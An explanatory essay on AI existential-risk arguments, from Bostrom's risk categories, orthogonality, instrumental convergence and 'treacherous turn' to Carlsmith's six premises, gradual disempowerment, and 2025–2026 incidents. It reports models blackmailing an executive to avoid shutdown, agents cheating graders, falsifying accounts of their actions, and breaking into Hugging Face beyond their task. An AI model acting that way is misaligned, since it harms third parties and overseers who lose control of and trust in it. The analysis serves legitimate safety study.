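His old argument that people die during any delay still has force. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of a world population of eight billion. Assuming that a superintelligence could save all of them from the day it was built, and that only people alive today count, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that the machine kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. In 2000 he believed that delay would bring no such benefit. He now thinks that building the machine with anything like present methods would almost certainly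 kill everyone, so the same wish to save people from death leads him to oppose it.

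## Nick Bostrom and the idea of existential risk

Yudkowsky did most of his work outside universities. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who wrote to the same mailing list, took the subject into academic philosophy. His central idea was existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying the potential of intelligent life from Earth. At first he judged this potential by whether humanity would become posthuman. His later argument about the dangers of superintelligence doesn't depend on that measure, so people who don't want to become posthuman can accept it.

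### From a mailing list to academic journals

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, they wanted a more academically respectable transhumanism, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that almost all political thinking treated the human condition as basically constant, and that transhumanists rejected this assumption.

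In April 1998 he told the Extropians' list that a usable version of the association's declaration was online. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) had 22 authors, including Bostrom, Pearce and the founders of *Extropy*. An early version described two possible tragedies. People might lose the benefits of technology through technophobia and needless bans, or intelligent life might go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The March 2009 version calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks and warns that "not all change is progress". This is much more guarded than the Extropians' dynamic optimism.

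The association's online journal published Bostrom's main paper on existential risk in 2002, when he was teaching at Yale. He then moved to Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, written for a Cambridge University Press handbook, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) discussed safe AI and the moral status of machines. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for another handbook, Müller (2020) included the singularity as one of the field's nine main debates, alongside topics such as privacy and bias.

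### Four kinds of existential disaster

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure. Genocide is terminal for a people but not for humanity. Thinning of the ozone layer is global, but humanity can recover from it. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it came about, it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

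Bostrom divided existential disasters into four categories, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

| Category | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. | A superintelligence turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. |
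| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. | A world government uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress for good. |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises very little of what was possible and desirable. | One uploaded mind makes itself superintelligent and prevents anyone else from uploading. |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value. | Competition eliminates every activity that isn't productive. |

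A bang is a disaster in which people go extinct. In a crunch they may live on for a very long time, but Bostrom still counted it as a disaster because they never become posthuman. A crunch need not be anyone's fault. It could happen because the technology simply proved too difficult, a case he called technological arrest. He concluded that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". This follows from his definition and doesn't mean that a society without advanced technology would soon die out.

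Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and did not want it to dominate people's thinking. He put the overall chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, but called this a subjective opinion.

His definition also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings in particular. If conscious, happy machines replaced humanity and settled the galaxy, a successionist could argue that they had fulfilled the potential of life from Earth. Anyone who rejects that conclusion would have to argue that a desirable future must include people, which the definition doesn't specify.

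### Building too late, or never

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. How the rule applies to AI depends largely on whether permanent stagnation counts as an existential disaster.

Suppose that building superintelligence soon carries a 20% risk of extinction. A worldwide ban would remove this risk, but it has a 30% chance of becoming permanent and keeping people from ever becoming posthuman. Under Bostrom's definition, building gives an 80% chance of an okay outcome and the ban only 70%, so Maxipok favours building. Someone who would be content with human life as it is would count even a permanent ban as okay, and so would prefer the ban.

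A temporary ban would not be an existential disaster, because it doesn't curtail anything permanently. Bostrom considered one exception. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would come too late for almost all of them. In that case, he wrote, the 150,000 deaths a day would already be part of an existential disaster. He left open whether to accept this premise.

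In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considered how much delay a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally should accept for extra safety. If civilisation can last for billions of years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. On this view, delay hardly matters as long as people eventually build superintelligence safely.

But in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he wanted it to come before advanced nanotechnology, because if nanotechnology came first, people would face the dangers of both. He favoured "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, and he counted superintelligence among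 the protective ones.

Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence 20%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, humanity has an 80% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. But if researchers use the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance rises to 81%, and waiting becomes slightly better. The argument for speed therefore depends on delay making superintelligence only a little safer. Now that AI is advancing much faster than the nanotechnology Bostrom feared, the argument also depends on some other danger taking nanotechnology's place.

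Most people probably don't share Bostrom's measure of a good future. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked American adults about brain implants that would greatly improve people's ability to process information, and 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, while only 13% thought it would be good. Doubts about one device don't show that people would reject every form of enhancement, but they also don't suggest a general wish to become posthuman.

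Some philosophers and lawyers oppose that goal. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes Leon Kass's fear that enhancement would dehumanise people, and Francis Fukuyama's fear that it would destroy the basis of equal rights. George Annas and two colleagues proposed making inheritable genetic changes to humans a crime against humanity, because they thought posthumans and ordinary people might try to enslave or exterminate each other. If the world followed such advice forever, the outcome might count as a crunch in Bostrom's scheme.

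Bostrom could reply that if people in the Stone Age had stopped developing technology, they would have lost nearly everything we now value. This is a good argument for allowing progress, but medicine, art and science have improved enormously without anyone becoming posthuman. A peaceful million years of ordinary human lives might fall short of what was possible, but few people would put it in the same category as extinction.

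*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) offered an improved classification that replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. This is easier to accept for people who want cures and plenty but don't want to be enhanced. But the new classification still counted permanent stagnation as an existential disaster.

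### Competition and the singleton

Bostrom's fourth category, the whimper, is a disaster that could happen without a hostile machine or a badly chosen goal. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) he described how ordinary competition could leave a world full of capable beings that have nothing we value.

Bostrom outlined the argument in the appendix to his 2002 paper. Biological evolution is slow because humans take many years to reproduce, whereas uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost immediately. Some would spend part of their resources on what he called "hobbies", activities that are worthwhile but not productive, while others would spend everything on growth.

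Suppose that two such groups start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on music and friendship and so grows by only 90%. After fifty years the second group owns about 7% of the total, and after a hundred years about 0.6%. It is still far richer than when it started, and it can go on enjoying itself as long as everyone respects its property. But the faster-growing group may take that property if nobody enforces the second group's rights to it.

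People enjoy play and friendship because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom saw no guarantee that future competition would reward the same things, or even consciousness. In the 2004 paper he imagined uploads that replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that work better, until no complete mind is left. In a later book he compared such a society to Disneyland without children.

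Bostrom's remedy was to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing those who had no hobbies. A country could not do this alone, because its rivals would outgrow it. He therefore thought the only solution might be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could contain many groups and ways of life.

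A singleton would also be dangerous. Bostrom's example of a crunch is a world government too stable to overthrow, and his shrieks include a small group that uses the first superintelligence to impose its values on everybody. A singleton can prevent a harmful race, but if it has bad aims, no rival remains to correct them. Whether it is better than competition depends on how likely people are to get its aims right on the first attempt.

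### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why the first superintelligence might become a singleton with bad aims. It has little to do with enhancing people. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" and wrote about an "intelligence explosion" instead, because writers had used "singularity" in too many senses and it had taken on techno-utopian, almost millenarian connotations.

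Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently, restates what Yudkowsky had concluded in the early 2000s. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom had already given the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and had warned against assuming that machines would have human motives.

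The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It can't calculate after people switch it off, and it can produce more digits with more computers. It therefore has reason to resist being switched off and to take more computers, even if it feels no fear or greed.

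A limited goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After finishing, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep building better instruments to check. Designers could tell it to stop when it was 95% sure, but they would have to foresee the problem.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether an AI project gains one depends on how long the rise to superintelligence takes and how far behind its rivals are. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would complete a week-long rise before the rival started, but in a ten-year rise the two would overlap for almost the whole period.

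The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom argued that human leaders hold back because war brings heavy losses, their plans may fail and they depend on other people to carry them out. A superintelligence might have less reason to worry about any of these.

Bostrom concluded from these theses that the default outcome of building superintelligence might well be an existential catastrophe. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, its makers could not assume that its goals were good, and almost any goal would give it reasons to take resources that people need. Good behaviour during testing would not prove that its goals were good, because a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn".

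None of these steps assumes that posthumans would be better than humans or that anyone should want to become posthuman. Someone who wants humanity never to change has at least as much to fear from the paperclip machine as a transhumanist does. Bostrom argued that the problem should take priority over almost everything else because of the enormous number of possible future lives, but the deaths of everyone alive today would be reason enough to worry.

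### Objections to the three theses

Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses. They held that a machine would need general intelligence to outwit all of humanity, which would include the ability to reflect on its goals, and that orthogonality is plausible only for a narrower skill at finding means to a given end. If they are right, a machine intelligent enough to take over might also be able to recognize that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal.

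But a machine that reflects on its goals still needs some standard for judging them. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it already has, so a true friend wouldn't choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. A paperclip maximiser would likewise keep its goal, because losing interest in paperclips would lead to fewer of them. He limited this argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which he thought humans might not have. It therefore works less well for a machine with competing drives, which might change its goals as people do.

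J. Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence with decision theory in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He found that rational agents tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep their options open, even when those desires are chosen at random. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concluded that the result only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe. A defender of Bostrom can answer that companies don't choose goals at random, but want AI systems to complete long and difficult tasks, for which money and computers are usually helpful.

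Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, suggested in 2019 that companies could get superhuman results from many specialised services, each with a limited task. No single agent would then pursue long-term goals. Bostrom had discussed a similar idea in his book and warned that a system that searches powerfully enough for solutions may find a dangerous one that nobody intended. Drexler's design might still be safer, but companies would have to resist customers who wanted a single agent to do everything.

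The claim that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage is the easiest to doubt, since several companies are now close behind one another and AI may improve over years instead of days. This makes it less likely that one project will take over the world, but it doesn't make the outcome good. Bostrom feared that in a world with many superintelligences and no singleton, competition would eliminate everything we value.

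### *Deep Utopia* and the timing of superintelligence

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumed that people had solved these problems and asked what they would then live for. AI would do every job better than they could, and technology could make even exercise and study unnecessary by giving people fit bodies and new knowledge directly. He thought people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, games with invented purposes, and traditions that connect them with others, but these may not be enough for someone who wants to be needed.

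In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returned to the question he had left open in 2002. He considered only the interests of people already alive, which he called a person-affecting perspective. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, because people grow old. He compared humanity to a heart patient who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

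He assumed that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that building it immediately kills everyone. Building it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as x is below about 97%. His general formula also accounts for a better quality of life, and the table applies it to a few cases.

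| Life expectancy if superintelligence succeeds | Highest acceptable risk if life is no better | Highest acceptable risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

Clark (2026) greatly understated the paper's argument in *Import AI 445* by summarising it as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing even if there is a "non-zero chance" that it kills the species.

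The 97% threshold applies to a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Bostrom also considered waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. In his model, it is usually best to launch at once if the risk is already low. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and waiting is pointless if it improves very slowly. Discounting future years of life generally lengthens the best delay, because the distant benefits then count for less.

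Bostrom summarized his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This makes sense if researchers can learn the most about safety from a nearly finished system. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A simplification in the model exaggerates the harm of short delays. It assumes that people face the same risk of death every year, which must be 2.5% to give a life expectancy of 40 years. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that only about 0.75% of people die each year. If superintelligence has a 20% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay must reduce that risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile at a death rate of 2.5%, but only by about half a point at the real rate.

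The more serious difficulty is that the calculation counts only years of life. By the same reasoning, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would be justified if the remaining 3% gained 1,400 years each, because the average gain would be 42 years per person. Hardly anyone would accept this, even if nobody knew in advance who would survive. A critic on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the related point that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that the person-affecting view may be one of several ethical theories in a "moral parliament", and that it is useful to work out what each implies.

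The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he found in Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom claims less than this criticism suggests. In his preface to the online version, he wrote that deciding which timeline is best would require considering other important factors, and that he had set aside an analysis based on minimising existential risk, which he might never finish. His 2003 argument, which counts all future lives, implies that a small gain in safety would justify a delay of millions of years. He does not explain in the 2026 paper how to weigh that conclusion against the new one.

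## What today's loss-of-control arguments assume

Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concerns a single machine that gains power too fast for anyone to respond. Later writers have restated the danger with weaker assumptions. Some expect AI systems to seek power over people. Others think people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. In 2026 AI agents from leading companies went far beyond the limits of their tests, and people disagree about whether this supports the fear that AI systems will seek power or only shows that the tests were badly run.

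### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and estimated how likely each was. He worked at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people.

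The six premises are claims about what will happen by 2070. Each estimate is the probability that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
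| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

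The product matches the figure of about 5% in Carlsmith's paper. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. People may also be reluctant to call a premise nearly certain, which lowers the final estimate when an argument has many premises. He reduced his argument to three premises and still got about 5%, but by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also regarded the product of the six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six being true.

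Treating the first two premises as certain today and keeping Carlsmith's other estimates gives an overall probability of about 10%. Raising the estimates for the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% instead gives about 12%. Neither change is large compared with how uncertain the estimates are.

Other people who assessed the same premises reached totals that are much further apart. Among the reviewers whose comments Carlsmith published, the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and Nate Soares of MIRI put it above 77%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough, or severe enough, to need attention now. Early in 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

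None of Carlsmith's premises requires an intelligence explosion or a conscious machine. He wrote that he was less concerned than some earlier writers with recursive self-improvement or with one project coming to dominate the world.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives a shorter version of the argument, but it assumes more. He claims that machines vastly superior to humans at whatever it takes to seize power are possible fairly soon, and that unless people align them, they may put other goals above human welfare. Carlsmith's version needs only systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks. That is easier to accept, but he then has to explain how such systems could defeat everyone else.

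### How training can produce unwanted goals

Carlsmith's third premise depends on how developers make AI systems. A programmer can write a goal into an ordinary program, such as a route planner that looks for the shortest journey. Today's leading systems acquire much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which no one writes the system's goals into it directly. The system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

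The scores may reward the wrong thing, because a grader can only imperfectly measure what the developers want. Even a perfect grader cannot distinguish between two systems that behave equally well for different reasons. One system might answer honestly because it has learned to value honesty, and another because honest answers have always scored best. If lying began to score higher, the two systems would behave differently.

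Training an AI agent to imitate its own successful attempts can quickly make cheating common. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of its attempts at a difficult task. Cheating succeeds 90% of the time and honest work 10% of the time, and developers train the next version to imitate only the successful attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 90 successful ones are cheats and 990 are honest, so the next version cheats about 8% of the time. The version after that cheats 45% of the time, and the one after that 88%. The rate would stay at 1% if honest work succeeded as often as cheating. If the task were impossible to do honestly, every successful attempt would be a cheat.

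Real training is more complicated, but OpenAI found a similar pattern when it investigated why its agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up and copied the original. It received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

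Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time, so it took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time there. The model received a reward in such cases too. OpenAI reviewed its agents' written reasoning and found that they had cheated and probed their surroundings increasingly often during training that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in.

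These findings describe how the agents behaved, which doesn't by itself show that they had acquired a goal. A habit of looking for shortcuts might disappear when shortcuts stop working, whereas an agent with a goal would look for another way to achieve it. After the break-in, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that many agents had kept working for days after finding the answer they needed, because they thought the grader would reject it. They were planning around what they believed the grader would accept, which looks more like pursuing a goal than following a habit.

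Häggström supports the claim about dangerous goals partly by noting that only a tiny fraction of possible values give any priority to human welfare. This is weak evidence about trained systems, because training does not choose values at random. Developers train their systems on human writing and reward helpful behaviour, so these systems are much more likely than a randomly chosen mind to have some concern for people. OpenAI's findings support a narrower worry, that training can teach a system to get good results by means its developers would forbid.

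### Whether failures would grow into a takeover

Carlsmith took several objections to his own argument seriously. Companies may not need systems that plan and understand the world in the way he describes if specialised services like those Drexler proposed can do most of the work. Tests may reveal many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. A system could pretend to be safe, but only if it had goals concerning what happened after its release, stood to gain from deceiving people and avoided detection.

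Early failures would also give people a chance to respond. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, and it would leave humanity far from losing all its power. Carlsmith expected governments and companies to react to serious accidents with recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States reduced their use of nuclear power, and people have mostly refrained from cloning humans for ethical reasons.

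He also explained how this kind of correction could fail. If AI systems take over much of AI research, their capabilities may rise faster than people can learn from accidents. If a safe system costs more or works less well than a risky one, careful developers will fall behind careless ones. And a system might make what Bostrom called the treacherous turn years after its release, if a crisis made it worth trying to seize power.

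Such a system would not need robots to act in the physical world. Häggström points out that it could deceive or manipulate people into acting for it, and Carlsmith adds that it could pay them. It might also gain influence by providing goods and services that people want. Some routes to power would still take time, since new technology often requires laboratories and physical experiments, and this would give people more opportunities to notice.

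Carlsmith also had a more general reason for doubt, which was that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong. He added that the people he talked to most about AI were mostly already worried about it, and that this had probably influenced his judgement in ways he could not fully correct.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose power even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever plotted against anyone. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep people alive and reasonably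 cooperative even when it doesn't care about them.

AI could remove the reason businesses have to produce what people want, which is that people spend what they earn from work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did the work instead, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and their wishes would have less influence on what businesses produce.

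Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 10%. Workers' income rises from 60 to 100, so they are richer but direct a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the workers' share falls to 5% instead, their income falls to 50 and they are poorer despite the tenfold growth in output. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

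Several pressures encourage companies to rely on AI instead of people. The competition that Dean Ball describes gives owners a reason to let AI systems run their companies. Developers can copy an AI system cheaply, whereas a new worker needs years of training. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow rules about wages and safety, but few such rules apply to AI. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make employers depend on AI sooner.

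The institutions could also weaken each other. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so gain more wealth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single system or event causes this kind of loss of control. Preventing it would therefore depend largely on whoever manages AI's place in society and makes sure people can still meet their needs.

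One weakness in the argument is that someone owns the AI systems and receives the profits. If ordinary people owned shares in AI companies, they could keep spending money and directing production even if none of them had a job. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems would make decisions too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee. Shareholders today cannot follow everything managers do either, but they can dismiss managers who serve them badly. The owners of an AI company would have similar control only if they could tell when its systems were serving them badly and had a real alternative.

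The claim about governments also has exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one after oil became a major source of public money. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government's income no longer depends mainly on its citizens' work. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army, and a government with capable AI might not.

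*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People would keep much of their influence if AI stopped improving while important work still required them. The steady share of output paid to workers also shows that earlier waves of automation did not start this loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on that forecast, but if it is right, the steady share in the past is not very reassuring.

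### Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies for Anthropic, in an experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*. In one invented scenario, a model in charge of a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

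The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. The experiment showed that models could choose a harmful action to avoid being replaced, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

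The incidents of 2026 involved real targets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

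METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

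The agents expected an automated grader to check how they had found their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused to take part after judging the activity malicious. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had falsified part of their account of their own actions, always in small trials. Whenever agents explained such attempts, their aim was to fool the automated grader rather than a person.

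For the investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, so that part of the explanation depends on OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate what "motives" caused serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

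Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. This fits poorly with the simple picture in which each agent protects itself to achieve its own goal. It also shows that a large group of agents can pursue a project without any one agent in charge of everything. But the group was far from perfectly coordinated, and agents sometimes interfered with each other's work.

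The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such an action, compared with about 3% of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

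In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made an agent believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. In others, an agent went beyond its task even though its instructions were correct. AISI could not establish whether the agents always understood that their targets were real. Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty over its own incidents. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected Claude to the real internet.

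In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision is some evidence against Carlsmith's fourth premise, since a company that finds a problem may decide not to deploy the system. It is weaker evidence about systems that hide their faults, because the tests revealed the faults in this one. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so withholding a model from the public does not prevent all the harm it could do.

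### Engineering failures or misaligned agents

Some observers see these incidents mainly as failures of ordinary precautions. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters meant to prevent misuse. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

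Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's technical report calls the later break-in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

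The engineering explanation is correct but incomplete. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, they could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they had learned in training. But poor isolation does not explain why hundreds of them joined an attack that agents themselves recognised as outside their task. OpenAI attributes this partly to training that had rewarded similar behaviour. Better isolation would contain that behaviour but would not undo the effects of the training.

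The hundredfold reduction is good evidence that safeguards help, but it may not make incidents rare. If people used a system a thousand times as much, there would be ten times as many incidents even at the lower rate. Anyone who obtained the model itself could also run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". His remark bears on whether the agents should be called malicious, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on malice. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suggests a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

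The incidents support part of Carlsmith's argument. Investigators observed agents breaking rules they understood, gaining access nobody had given them and trying to deceive a grader. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting credentials and information for the group. This resembles the instrumental convergence that Bostrom predicted.

In these incidents, the agents' actions came from trying to pass tests, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. The claim that more capable systems would seek power over people for their own long-term purposes is an inference, and the claim that they would succeed is a further one. The incidents also provide little evidence about gradual disempowerment, which depends on how institutions respond to AI that works as its owners intend.

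### Which assumptions the arguments need

Neither argument needs most of the assumptions that people associate with the singularity.

| Assumption | Carlsmith's argument | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | Optional | Absent |
| A single dominant machine | Optional | Absent |
| Machine awareness | Needed as knowledge, but not as consciousness | Absent |
| Inevitability | Absent | Absent |
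| A posthuman ideal | Absent | Absent |
| Further progress in AI | Needed | Needed |

A sudden takeoff would make Carlsmith's scenario more likely by leaving less time to correct failures. But the scenario could also unfold slowly if dangerous systems keep appearing and nobody finds a practical way to align them. Carlsmith counts the combined power that different systems gain, so people could lose control to many rival machines, none of which rules the others, or to a single dominant machine like Bostrom's.

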